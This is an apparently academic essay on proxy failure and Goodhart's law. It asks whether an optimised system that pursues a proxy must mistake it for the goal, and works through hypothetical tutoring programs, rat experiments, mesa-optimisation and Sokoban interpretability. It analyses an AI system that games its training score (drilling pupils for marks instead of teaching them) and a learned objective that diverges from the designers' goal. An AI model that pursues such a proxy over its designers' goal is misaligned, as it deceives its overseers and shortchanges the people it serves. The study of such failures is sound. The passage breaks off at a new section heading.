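# Mistaking a proxy for the goal: what an optimised system must represent to do it

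## Goals, proxies and the ways a system can pursue a proxy

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal they cannot measure directly or cheaply. Schools use test scores to represent what pupils have learned, companies use quarterly returns to represent the value of the firm, and developers of machine-learning systems use a numerical score to represent the behaviour they want. The substitution works while the proxy and the goal rise together, but rewarding the proxy tends to weaken that relationship. The best-known version of this observation is Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975.

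When a system pursues a proxy instead of the goal, people often describe this as a mistake. They say that a school has confused marks with learning, or that a machine has mistaken its score for the task. This is a claim about what the system represents, and it may be false. A system can pursue a proxy without representing anything, or while accurately representing that the proxy is not the goal. It is harder to say whether confusing the two requires something like a belief that they are identical, and asking that question properly requires some vocabulary.

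### Four roles and a rat bounty

John and colleagues gathered about two dozen cases, from central banking to peacocks' tails, and described all of them with the same four roles. A regulator gives feedback in pursuit of a goal, which is the state of the system it tries to bring about. Agents are whatever the regulator rewards or selects, and the proxy is the output or property of the agents that the regulator bases its feedback on.

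John and colleagues open with a case from Hanoi. In 1902 the French colonial government, afraid of bubonic plague, offered a reward for every dead rat. Michael Vann, the historian who found the records in the colonial archives, told Gilbert (2018), in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, that the daily totals began at 500 rats and at one point passed 20,000. Officials didn't want thousands of carcasses at city hall, so they switched to paying a cent for each tail. After about three months they discovered live rats without tails just outside the city. Villagers in the suburbs were farming rats, and a black market supplied Hanoi with tails from all over northern Vietnam. When the government ended the programme, John and colleagues report, people released the now worthless animals and the rat population surged. In this case the government was the regulator, the goal was fewer rats, the proxy was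 corpses and later tails, and the agents were the people who brought them in.

John and colleagues use "proxy failure" for any divergence of proxy from goal under this kind of pressure, even a partial one. They expect the pressure wherever the regulator's feedback has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to offer ways of producing the proxy that do not serve the goal equally well. In Hanoi, a rat catcher could get a tail in at least three ways. He could kill a rat in the sewers, which reduced the population; cut off the tail and let the rat go, which left the population unchanged; or breed rats, which made the problem worse. The bounty was the same in each case. John and colleagues think divergence becomes more likely as a system grows more complex, though they say this hypothesis still needs rigorous testing.

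Hanoi's government could not reward the goal itself. A running census of living rats was not feasible, and even with one the government could not have rewarded individual catchers for a fall in the total. John and colleagues add that no regulator can foresee every consequence of what agents might do, and that choosing consistently between options means ranking them on a single scale, which amounts to having a proxy. Pressure on a proxy does not always make it useless, however. The scheme may collapse first, as Hanoi's did, or the regulator may keep raising the level it demands, as has happened with school grades. Some proxies stay informative throughout the inflation.

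None of the four roles requires a mind. A peahen that picks a mate by his plumage is a regulator whose goal is fit offspring, but John and colleagues attribute that goal to her only because it explains her behaviour. Agents can be entirely passive, and proxy failure can occur without any intention to cheat or any representation of the goal. One thing can also fill two roles. A department manager is an agent to head office and a regulator to the staff. Similarly, a program selected by a training process may itself select among plans.

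### A tutoring program

John and colleagues give education as one of their cases, with knowledge and skills as the goal, test scores as the proxy, and teachers and schools as the agents. In a hypothetical version, a program replaces the teachers. Its developers want it to produce learning but cannot observe learning, so they test the pupils and train the program on the marks. For each topic, the program can either teach the topic, which adds 10 units of learning and 10 points on the test, or drill past papers, which adds 2 units of learning and 14 points.

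The numbers are invented, and nobody in the example can observe the units of learning directly. Suppose that after enough training the program uses drills. This is easy to predict from the way its developers score it, but it doesn't show what happens inside the program.

### Three senses of "target"

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised *for* from what it optimises. By its definition, a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because although a person searched through possible designs for one that keeps water in a bottle, the cap itself searches for nothing. Image classifiers are generally not optimisers either,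 since training has shaped them to make few errors but they do not search for ways to make fewer. A planner that predicts the outcomes of its options and chooses by scoring them is an optimiser. The definition depends on the algorithm a system runs, so behaviour alone does not determine whether the system is an optimiser.

The word "target" in Goodhart's law has at least three senses. It can mean what training selects for, which for the tutoring program is marks. Hubinger and colleagues call this the base objective. It is outside the program and no longer affects what the program does once training has finished. "Target" can also mean the objective a planner uses to score its options, which they call the mesa-objective. The programmers do not write this objective into the program; it is whatever objective did well enough in training, so it could be marks, learning, or something nobody thought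 of, such as the number of pages a pupil completes. Finally, "target" can mean the state that the system's actions aim at, such as a pupil having worked through every past paper.

A success metric is a quantity that measures how good a state is, whereas a target state is a condition of the world that the system tries to bring about. The base objective and the mesa-objective are both success metrics. Systems typically acquire target states by optimising for a success metric. For example, a program may find that completed papers precede high marks and start pursuing completed papers. If its developers then stop it from learning, it pursues the target states it already has. A program that keeps learning also revises its target states as it pursues them.

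In an example from Hubinger and colleagues' paper, training rewards a program for reaching a door, and every door in the training mazes is red. The program may come to score its options by whether they lead to something red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it would then head for a red object. Training selected for reaching doors, but the program scores its options by redness, and the state it pursues is being next to a red object, such as a chair.

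Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioural objective, which is roughly what an observer would infer from the system's behaviour. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap. Tutoring programs that always drill look the same to such an observer, even if they work differently. The developers' goal, learning, need not be a target of the program in any of these senses.

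### Reward, policy and value

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The reward function is the rule that scores states or actions. The tutoring program's reward function gives a drilling lesson 14 and a teaching lesson 10.

Course slides from Vanderbilt University (2019), like much teaching on the subject, say that the reward signal "defines the goal" of the problem. This definition is harmless when stating and solving a mathematical problem, but anyone using it to ask whether a system confuses a proxy with a goal has already assumed that the two are identical. It is better to treat reward as a proxy and reserve the word "goal" for what the designer wanted.

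Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines a policy as the rule that the program uses to select actions. It is a function π(s, a) that gives the probability of taking action a in state s. A tutor that always drills has π(s, drill) = 1 for every pupil s. The policy alone determines behaviour, and its definition doesn't require it to contain a term for reward.

The value function gives the total reward that the program can expect from a state onwards. In the most common version, later rewards count for less, and the value of a state is the expected sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. Rose-Hulman (2020), an engineering college, uses a small grid to teach the difference between reward and value. Each step gives a reward of −0.04, and the exits give +1 and −1. Ignoring discounting and failed moves, if a program takes three ordinary steps and then collects the +1,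 the value at the start of that path is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88, although the immediate reward is −0.04. Similarly, a lesson that brings few marks this week and many next month has a low immediate reward but a high value. But the value function still measures only reward. A tutor with a perfect value function would forecast future marks perfectly, but those forecasts might contain no information about learning.

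### What counts as a representation

Saying that a tutor represents the score, or represents learning, makes a claim about its internal states, but disciplines disagree about what that claim is. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), who come from neuroscience, computer science and philosophy, doubt that even they could all accept one definition of representation. In *Use and usability*, they instead sort existing uses of the term into three levels.

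On the loosest usage of "represent", common in machine learning, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents her excitement. A more demanding usage requires the information to be useful for the system's goals, in a format the system could use, or both. The retina, for example, carries information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process the signal further before that information is easy to extract. The third usage requires the system to actually use the state, which researchers can test by intervening on the state and checking whether behaviour changes. Baker and colleagues do not rank the three usages, since different research projects need different ones.

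The loosest usage, on which a system represents whatever it carries information about, is too weak for deciding whether a system has confused a proxy with the goal. Information is a statistical relation, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, writes as I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), the amount by which knowing the value of Y reduces uncertainty about X. Pupils' marks usually correlate with their learning, so a tutor's internal record of marks also carries information about learning. If that were enough for representation, every tutor that tracked marks would also represent learning, and we could not describe a tutor that represents only one of them.

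Information alone also doesn't make error possible. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches to the left for an object on her right. Her visual system carries as much information about the object as it would without the glasses. It seems natural to say that she misrepresents where the object is, but the loosest usage of "represent", which requires only that a system carry information, gives no grounds for saying so.

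A representation can therefore be defined as an internal state that carries information about something, that the system uses because of that information, and that can be wrong. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) proposes criteria of this form for language models. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts the same three criteria for patterns of activity in neural networks. The philosopher Nicholas Shea gives a closely related account in which internal entities stand in exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation, and interact in processes that serve some task.

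Yetman accepts the parts about information and use but rejects the requirement that error be possible. Harding wants correct representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure, and Yetman replies that accuracy by itself explains neither. A driver who reads a good map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and a driver whose map shows only the highways correctly will do well if he stays on them. These are fair objections to using error as a test of representation in general. But confusion is a kind of error, so explaining what a confused system gets wrong requires an account that allows for error.

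### Five tutors that all choose drilling

Five different programs could produce the same drilling lessons.

| Tutor | Represents the score? | Represents learning? | Relation between the two inside the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | No | No | None |
| Score-only | Yes | No | None |
| Merged | Only through a shared state | Only through a shared state | One state does duty for both |
| Mistaken | Yes | Yes | A false belief links them as one thing |
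| Knowing | Yes | Yes | The program represents that they differ |

The habit tutor holds a table that pairs descriptions of pupils with lessons, and every lesson is drilling. Training removed the entries that earned fewer marks, and nothing left in the table represents marks or learning. Yetman discusses such look-up tables because some critics think that large language models are little more than that. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12, and the habit tutor likewise has no lesson for a pupil unlike any in its table. Language models often do better on unfamiliar inputs. Yetman cites a model that researchers trained on transcripts of the board game Othello with a quarter of the game tree missing. When they tested it on games from the full tree, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time. This is good evidence that the model is not just a table, though Yetman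 does not regard success on unfamiliar inputs as conclusive proof of representation.

The score-only tutor is a planner. It predicts 14 points for drilling and 10 for teaching, so it chooses drilling. It has no state whose function is to track learning, so it cannot mistake the score for learning.

The merged tutor has a single estimate of how well a pupil is doing, which draws on her marks and her ability to explain a step in her own words. The program uses this estimate both to forecast test results and to decide whether she understands enough to move on. If marks dominate the estimate, drilling raises it most. It is not obvious what this merged estimate represents. Baker and colleagues describe a similar puzzle about people who see faces in electrical outlets. If a brain area responds in the same way to faces and outlets, we could say that it correctly represents "face or outlet" or that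 it misrepresents outlets as faces, depending on what we take the area to be for. If its function is to find other people, responding to an outlet is an error. Likewise, the merged estimate could be an accurate representation of some blend of marks and learning or an inaccurate representation of learning, and the estimate alone does not determine which.

The mistaken tutor keeps separate records of a pupil's score and her learning, plus an identity belief, which is a state that links the two as one quantity under two names. When it forecasts 14 points from drilling, it enters 14 units in the record of learning, and it chooses drilling for the sake of learning. If the link were corrected and the tutor had the true figures, it would switch to teaching. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a thought experiment with a related structure, in which a network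 judges whether things are the same, such as the expressions on two faces. The network carries out the right procedure nearly but not perfectly. On some inputs it represents two things as the same when they are not, which may help to explain why it gives the wrong answer. The merged tutor cannot make this kind of error because it has no state that represents sameness.

Drilling for the sake of learning does not by itself show that a tutor believes marks and learning are the same thing, either. A tutor that only overrated marks as evidence of learning would make the same choice, just as a cook can trust a faulty oven dial without thinking that the dial is the heat.

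The knowing tutor makes no mistake. It forecasts that teaching will produce 10 units of learning and 10 points, and that drilling will produce 2 units of learning and 14 points. It represents learning and points as different quantities, and scores its options by points. This is knowing pursuit. The rat farmers of Hanoi are a plain example, since people who breed rats for their tails don't believe they are ridding the city of rats. If anyone mistook tails for fewer rats, it was the officials, who by Vann's account thought their plan a great success when thousands of tails came in, though even they may only have trusted a bad indicator.

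Conflation means treating the proxy and the goal as one thing, and only the merged tutor and the mistaken tutor are candidates for it. That leaves three questions. Does conflation require a belief that the proxy and the goal are identical, or is a merged representation enough, even though it contains no identifiable belief of that kind? How does either condition arise in a system that learns from a proxy or plans with one? And since the habit tutor and the score-only tutor cannot confuse the two, what must a system be able to represent before it can?

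## Pursuing a proxy without representing the goal

A tutoring program can raise marks at the expense of learning even if none of its internal states represents learning. The habit tutor does this with a table of lessons, and the score-only tutor does it by forecasting marks. Both programs are invented, but proxy failure in general doesn't require a system to represent the goal, so it can happen without the system confusing the proxy with the goal.

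### Feedback and more than one route

John and colleagues give two conditions for pressure towards proxy failure, that feedback depends on the proxy and that some routes to the proxy serve the goal better than others. Neither condition concerns what the agents know. Suppose a developer has a large stock of simple tutoring programs. Half of them always teach, which adds 10 units of learning and 10 marks per topic, and half always drill, which adds 2 units and 14 marks. At the end of each term the developer copies every program in proportion to the marks it produced. The ratio of drillers to teachers then grows by a factor of 1.4 each term, reaching 1.4¹⁰, or about 29 to 1, after ten terms. Average marks per topic have risen from 12 to about 13.9, while average learning has fallen from 6 units to about 2.3. No individual program has changed, and each could be a single line of code.

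In this example both kinds of program existed from the start, but selection can also work on variants that arise by chance. John and colleagues argue that even when agents are passive and variation is random, the system will eventually find whatever produces the proxy most efficiently. One of their examples is the newborn marsupial, which has to crawl to its mother's teat. They treat the mother as the regulator, the quality of her offspring as the goal, and the newborn's speed in reaching the teat as the proxy. A newborn with large, strong forearms may get there before its siblings. But John and colleagues suggest that the spread of this trait may have permanently kept marsupials from some ways of life, since there are no marsupial whales or bats. The evolutionary history is speculative, but the example is a good illustration because nobody would suggest that the newborn has mistaken speed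 for quality.

The argument shows that proxy failure doesn't require a system to represent the goal. It doesn't show that any particular system lacks such a representation, and the officials in Hanoi certainly had one. It is clear what the drilling programs in my example fail to deliver, because their developer wants pupils to learn. It is less clear what a "goal" could be in cases with no designer, such as evolution, which has no aims.

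### The peahen's as-if goal

A peahen that prefers showy males will tend to pick healthy fathers for her chicks, as long as showy plumage and health go together. John and colleagues write that she may act as if to optimise her offspring's fitness, although she might not consciously represent or monitor that goal. Biologists use the term teleonomic reasoning for explaining a trait by what it is good for, without supposing that anyone intended it. Such an explanation is compatible with a brain that only responds more strongly to brighter tails and with one that unconsciously represents fitness. Only evidence about the peahen herself could decide between them.

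John and colleagues published their article with twenty commentaries, several of which disputed its talk of goals. One commentator argued that words like "goal" and "agent" are misleading in a theory meant to cover systems without intentions, and proposed the language of adaptive control instead. In that language, a controller receives a signal about the state of a target system. A problem arises when the target adjusts to the controller so that the signal indicates the desired state whether or not the target is in it. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the point of view. Drug addiction is a failure by the standard of a person's long-term plans, but her dopamine system is working as it should. The commentator would judge such cases from the point of view of the more encompassing system.

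John and colleagues like the idea of treating organisms as hierarchies of control systems, but they reply that a controller's target state is just a goal. They also doubt that the larger system always supplies the right standard. A company that makes its products addictive may serve the market's apparent goal of profit while defeating the goals of its customers. The customers are the smaller systems here, and their goals seem to matter more.

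Another commentator accused John and colleagues of equating natural selection with intentional choice. A person can take a step that brings no benefit now because of what it will lead to later, whereas natural selection cannot favour a trait for what it may one day become. John and colleagues answer that they claimed only a functional equivalence between the two processes, which explains why proxies fail under both. This is a good answer about proxy failure, but the difference matters a great deal for conflation. To act for the sake of a later outcome, a system needs an internal state that represents the outcome before the outcome occurs, and a system without such a state has nothing to confuse with the proxy.

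Another objection was that beauty may be part of the peahen's true goal, since her sons will inherit their father's plumage and attract mates with it. In that case, no proxy has failed. John and colleagues concede that it is always possible to find some goal at which a system is succeeding. They then imagine a second population of peafowl on another island, where a predator catches males with above-average tails. Other things being equal, these birds would waste less energy on display and have greater average fitness, so by that standard the first population's preferences have reduced its fitness.

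I think the concession is correct, and it means that proxy failure is always relative to a goal that somebody assigns. Confusion depends instead on what a system's internal states represent. An observer who redescribes a peahen's goal doesn't change what her internal states represent, and so doesn't change whether she has confused plumage with fitness.

### Testing for a represented outcome

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and their colleagues developed a way to test whether an animal acts because it represents an outcome, working largely with rats that press levers for food. They count an action as goal-directed only if it meets two criteria. The belief criterion requires the action to depend on a representation of the causal link between the action and its outcome. The desire criterion requires it to depend on a representation of the outcome's current value. Dickinson's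 2016 definition, quoted in *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* (Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science), adds that the two representations must interact in a way that makes the action a sensible means to the goal.

Experimenters can test the belief criterion by breaking the causal link between an action and its outcome. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the usual procedure. A rat learns to press a lever for a food pellet, and the experimenter then starts delivering pellets whether or not it presses. If the rat has learned that pressing causes pellets, it should now press less, and rats typically do.

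The outcome-devaluation test checks whether behaviour meets the desire criterion. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* describes the standard version. In separate sessions, a rat learns to press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar solution. The experimenter then lets it eat as much as it likes of one of these, say the pellets, so that it no longer wants them. Finally, the rat is given both levers at once, but neither delivers anything. Rats typically press the sugar lever more.

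The last stage must withhold the rewards. If the levers still worked, a rat could press for a pellet, find it unappealing and gradually stop, without representing pellets when it pressed. Without rewards, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that this lever produces pellets and that pellets are now unappealing. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) describes an early version of the test. Hungry rats earned one food by pressing a lever and received another free. They pressed less after learning an aversion to the earned food than after learning an aversion to the free one, so the change was not just a general effect of having been ill.

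A rat can also fail the test, as in *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*. The rats chose between a lever for cocaine and a lever for saccharin, a sweetener, and they chose cocaine only about 27% of the time. For three days, the experimenters let one group drink saccharin and then injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. The group's saccharin intake fell from 26.9 ml to 4.3 ml, so the devaluation worked. Yet in the unrewarded test, these rats divided their presses between the levers much as the comparison group did (F(1,18) = 0.65, p > 0.4), and both groups still preferred the saccharin lever. By the desire criterion, the devalued group's preference had become a habit, because it persisted even though they would now drink very little saccharin.

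Failing to detect an effect is weak evidence that there is none. *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior* compared rats that pressed for sugar with rats that pressed for sugar mixed with alcohol. Devaluation made no detectable difference in one group that worked for the mixture (P = 0.53). It reduced pressing in a group that worked for sugar on the same schedule (P = 0.026) and in a group that worked for the mixture on a different schedule (P = 0.039). In direct comparisons, however, the first group did not differ significantly from the other two (P = 0.25 and P = 0.16). The evidence that those two groups were goal-directed is therefore stronger than the evidence that the first group differed from them by acting out of habit.

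A rat that passes also represents less than one might expect. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 experiment by Balleine in which rats that were not hungry learned to press a lever for a new food. When the rats were later hungry, only those that had already eaten the food while hungry pressed more, although the food was now worth more to all of them. Their pressing depended on a value they had learned by eating the food, and not directly on their bodies' need for nutrition.

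A rat can represent pellets, and what pellets are worth to it, without representing nutrition or the number of its descendants. Evolution shaped its tastes because they served those ends, but the rat pursues the food. Ainslie (2024) argues the same about people in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*. Natural selection is too slow to set goals within a lifetime, so goals have to rest on patterns of reward. Birth control, for example, can increase people's welfare while reducing the number of their children. People who use it usually know that sex serves reproduction.

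The same limit would apply to a devaluation test on the tutoring programs. If a developer could make marks worthless to a program without retraining it, the habit tutor would keep drilling and the score-only tutor would stop. But the knowing tutor, which also represents learning but still chooses by marks, would stop too. The test shows whether a system represents the devalued outcome, but not whether it also represents things it doesn't pursue.

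### What the frog represents

Even when a state clearly guides behaviour, it can be hard to say what the state represents. The standard example in philosophy is the frog. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues, in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, described nerve fibres in the frog's visual system that respond strongly to small dark objects moving across its field of view. In a pond most such objects are insects, and the frog snaps at them, but it will also snap at a lead pellet moving past it.

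The frog's internal signal could represent at least three things: a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing. Whether the frog is wrong in a given case depends on which of these the signal represents.

| What passes the frog | If the signal means "fly" | If it means "food" | If it means "small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| An edible beetle | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
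| A poisonous fly | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| A lead pellet | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |

The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that the frog's signal represents food. On her view, a signal's content depends on what has to be true for the systems that use it to do their job, and snapping and swallowing only helped the frog's ancestors when they caught something nutritious. Karen Neander holds that the signal represents a small dark moving thing, because the frog's visual system has the function of responding to such things, and scientists explain the frog's abilities in those terms. Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot settle the question, because flies and moving specks went together where frogs evolved, so a mechanism that helped frogs catch one equally helped them catch the other.

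The speck is a proxy for food, so the dispute bears on what it takes to mistake a proxy for a goal. On Neander's reading, the frog that swallows a pellet has represented the proxy correctly and doesn't represent food at all, so it is unlucky but hasn't misperceived anything. On Millikan's reading, the frog does represent food and is wrong about where it is, which is a real but modest error. The frog doesn't have separate states for specks and food on either reading, so it can't falsely believe that they are the same.

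Fred Dretske suggested narrowing down the candidates for what a state represents by checking whether the system has several ways of detecting the same thing. Suppose an animal can detect food by sight, smell and taste, and each of these produces the same internal state. No single appearance is then present every time the state occurs, so it is more natural to say that the state represents food. The state might still represent "whatever looks, smells or tastes like this", but Dretske's suggestion gives us a reason to check how many ways a trained system can detect the goal before deciding that one of its states represents the goal and not just the proxy.

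### Coins and tones that stand in for food

Some animals respond to a signal for food as though it were food, which makes them better candidates than the frog for having one representation that covers both. Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for shows and advertising, described several such cases in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961). They rewarded a raccoon with food for picking up a coin and dropping it into a metal box. The raccoon easily learned to pick up the coin, but it had trouble letting go. It would rub the coin against the inside of the box and pull it back out before releasing it. When the Brelands required two coins, the raccoon rubbed them together and dipped them in and out of the box, much as raccoons handle food. The habit got worse with practice, even though it delayed the raccoon's meals, and the Brelands gave up on the act.

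Several explanations fit the raccoon's behaviour, and it may not have mistaken the coins for food. The coins might have activated the raccoon's representation of food, which then set off its usual ways of handling food. Or the coins might have come to trigger the handling directly, without any representation of food. The rubbing does not suggest a plan based on a false belief about coins, because it brought the raccoon no food and the raccoon had every opportunity to learn this. The Brelands described the rubbing as a drift towards instinctive behaviour.

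Peter Holland's experiments with rats, from the early 1980s onwards, separate these explanations better. He first sounded a tone before giving rats food, until the tone signalled food. He then sounded the tone without food and made the rats ill with lithium chloride. When later offered the food, they ate less of it than control rats did, even though they had never been ill after eating it. The simplest explanation is that the tone activated a representation of the food, which the rats then associated with the illness. If the tone had only triggered a response such as approaching the food cup, the rats would have had no reason to find the food itself unappealing.

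This is good evidence that the rats used one representation for both the food and its signal while they were learning about the illness. But it does not show that they could not tell a tone from food. Holland later found that with much more training, the tone no longer stood in for food in new aversion learning, even though the rats' response to the tone still depended on the food's value. This suggests that the tone still reminded them of the food in some sense.

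Two things follow for the merged tutor. First, a system can use one representation for both proxy and goal in one process and keep them apart in others, so we can only usefully ask whether it has merged them in a particular process. Second, merging made the rats averse to food that had never made them ill, and this apparently did not require them to believe that tones are food. It remains open whether some cases of mistaken identity involve such a belief anyway.

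### What general competence requires

Researchers can study artificial systems more directly, by proving theorems about them and examining their internals. In reinforcement learning, a world model predicts how the environment will change in response to actions. Some programs have one built in, but it was unclear whether "model-free" programs, which do not, could become generally capable without acquiring one.

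Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that under certain conditions they cannot. The theorem concerns an agent that receives a goal as an input and chooses actions to achieve it. Goals can be simple, such as reaching a certain state, or they can consist of up to n subgoals in sequence, and a goal may also offer alternatives. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its probability of success only has to be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, for every goal up to depth n. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Then anyone who can see which actions the agent chooses for which goals can compute an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

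|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For example, suppose P is 0.5 and the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.5). If it does this well for goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate is within 0.1 of the truth, and for goals of up to 401 steps, within 0.05. So an agent that often fails must still encode a good model if it can handle very long goals.

The proof works by offering the agent choices between incompatible subgoals. Suppose we want to know how often a certain lesson leaves pupils ready to move on. We could ask a tutor to commit to either at most 60 successes in 100 lessons or more than 60. A competent tutor commits to the more likely outcome. We can repeat the question with other numbers until we find where the tutor switches, then work out the probability that its choices reflect.

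Richens and colleagues also proved that this does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent can be optimal even if its choices carry no information about the transition probabilities. The theorem therefore does not show that a simple optimised system, such as a frog or a habit tutor that only needs the right next move, must encode how the world works.

Richens and colleagues tested agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They recovered fairly accurate models of the environment even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as those agents did well on average. The theorem covers only environments that the agent observes fully, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the idea to partially observed ones.

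The theorem shows that an outsider can extract the information from the agent's choices taken as a whole, which is less than the word "contain" may suggest. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they have not shown that the agent uses a model, for instance to plan, or that it knows anything in a deeper sense. If a representation has to be a state that the system uses because of the information it carries, then showing that the information exists is not enough to show that the agent has a representation.

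### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Experiments on a puzzle-playing network come closer to showing that a network uses what it represents. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid of walls until every box is on a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban well without a built-in world model. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict two things about each square from the network's internal activity: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes that read the board itself, which suggests that the network had already computed much of the player's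 future route.

Bush and colleagues then changed these internal states to see whether the network's behaviour would change too. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the activity to represent the long route as the plan. For routes that the player would walk, the network then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered. For routes along which the player would push a box, it did so in 56% to 81% of cases. Random changes of similar size worked much less often, although in the first layer they still produced the long box route about 32% of the time. These results are strong evidence that the network uses the states as a plan.

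Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. Groups of units that they call path channels store the directions in which boxes and the player will move. The connections between these channels encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a learned world model. The network extends possible paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the target squares, and prunes paths that run into obstacles. Wiping the memory of all 59 path channels at each step reduced the share of levels solved by about 58%. Wiping the 37 other channels reduced it by about 11%, while wiping a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by about 41%, so the number of channels wiped doesn't explain the difference on its own.

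### Why a world model is not yet a goal

A network that represents target squares and plans a way to them need not represent its designers' goal, because a world model is only a set of predictions about what follows from what. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists what a world model's knowledge may include: the structure of environments, how their states evolve, the consequences of actions, and the relationships between observations, actions and outcomes. The list does not include what anyone wants from the environment. Likewise, the environments in Richens and colleagues' theorem have no reward function, and somebody gives the agent its goal from outside. Their method for recovering how the world changes requires that goal as an input.

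Suppose two tutoring programs share a perfect world model, so both correctly predict how much learning and how many points each kind of lesson will add. One program scores its options by points and chooses drills, while the other scores them by learning and chooses teaching. Nothing in their shared predictions indicates which of the two quantities the developers care about.

These programs represent learning, but a world model doesn't have to, because it can leave out whatever doesn't help with prediction or choice. A program that only has to raise marks might predict them well enough from past marks and hours of drilling. If it could also raise learning when a developer asked it to, the reasoning behind the theorem suggests that its choices would have to encode how lessons affect learning. A more generally competent system is therefore more likely to carry information about the goal, even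 if it has only ever pursued the proxy. But it could carry that information without representing learning as the thing that marks are supposed to measure.

In Sokoban, a proxy is hard to tell apart from the goal because the designers want the boxes on the target squares, the reward depends on getting them there, and the network's plans end at those squares. By representing the squares, the network therefore represents the state the designers want, whether or not it represents anything about designers or rewards. Other networks have turned out after training to pursue the wrong object, because the right and wrong objects had always appeared together. We could tell whether the Sokoban network represents anything beyond the squares only by testing it on levels where the marked squares are not where the designers want the boxes, and ordinary Sokoban has no such levels.

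## Is mistaking two things for one a false belief that they are identical?

The merged tutor uses one internal estimate for both a pupil's marks and her learning, so it seems natural to say that it has confused the two. But confusing one thing with another sounds like having a false belief about them, namely that they are the same, and it is hard to see how a program with a single estimate could believe that. This worry amounts to an argument against calling the merged tutor confused:

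1. To conflate X with Y is to believe that X is Y.
2. Believing that X is Y takes one representation of X and another of Y.
3. A system with no separate representation of the goal lacks one of these two.
4. So such a system cannot conflate the proxy with the goal.

If the argument is sound, the only one of the five tutors that could conflate anything is the mistaken tutor, which keeps separate records of marks and learning and falsely links them. The reasoning is valid and premise 3 is little more than a definition, so anyone who thinks the merged tutor is confused has to reject premise 1 or premise 2. Philosophers have argued about both premises, though their examples are mostly people who mistake one individual for another.

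### Two models of confusion

Unnsteinsson (2016), in *Confusion is corruptive belief in false identity*, distinguishes combinatory confusion, which is taking two things for one, from separatory confusion, which is taking one thing for two. To illustrate the first, he imagines a dog that chases two similar rabbits but only ever sees one at a time. If the rabbits swap places behind a rock, the dog carries on as though it were chasing a single rabbit. Lois Lane shows separatory confusion when she thinks that Superman and Clark Kent are different men. A system that conflated a proxy with a goal would be a case of combinatory confusion.

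Unnsteinsson then describes two models of confusion. The Frege model is named after the logician Gottlob Frege, who pointed out that someone can think of Venus as the morning star and as the evening star without realising that they are the same object. On this model, being confused means getting an identity wrong in one's beliefs. Unnsteinsson's definition of the combinatory case has three parts. The thinker holds explicit attitudes about both a and b, such as a hope about one and a fear about the other. In fact, a and b are different. And the thinker either believes that a = b or lacks the belief that a ≠ b.

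The last clause makes the definition very broad. Suppose the burglar and the gardener are different men, and a detective wonders whether they are the same. She lacks the belief that they are different, so by this definition she is confused, although most people would say she is only unsure. Unnsteinsson accepts that suspending judgement can amount to confusion, and admits that this is surprising. Premise 1 uses the narrower and more familiar idea that a confused thinker believes the two things are one.

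The second model takes its name from Ruth Millikan, whose reading of the frog's signal depended on what the signal is for. *On Unclear and Indistinct Ideas* (Millikan, 1994) treats a concept as an ability to identify something again, and people who have an ability can still fail when they use it. When someone misidentifies what she is thinking about, each central case is "an act that muddies the very content of the thought involved", rather than an innocent false judgement. Unnsteinsson develops this into a model that he describes as influenced by Millikan, not as an exact account of her view. On this model, a representation is confused if the number of things it applies to differs from the number its user in effect takes it to apply to. The dog has one representation, whose function is to track one rabbit, but there are two rabbits, so the representation is confused even if the dog has no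 further belief about them.

### The man called Phil
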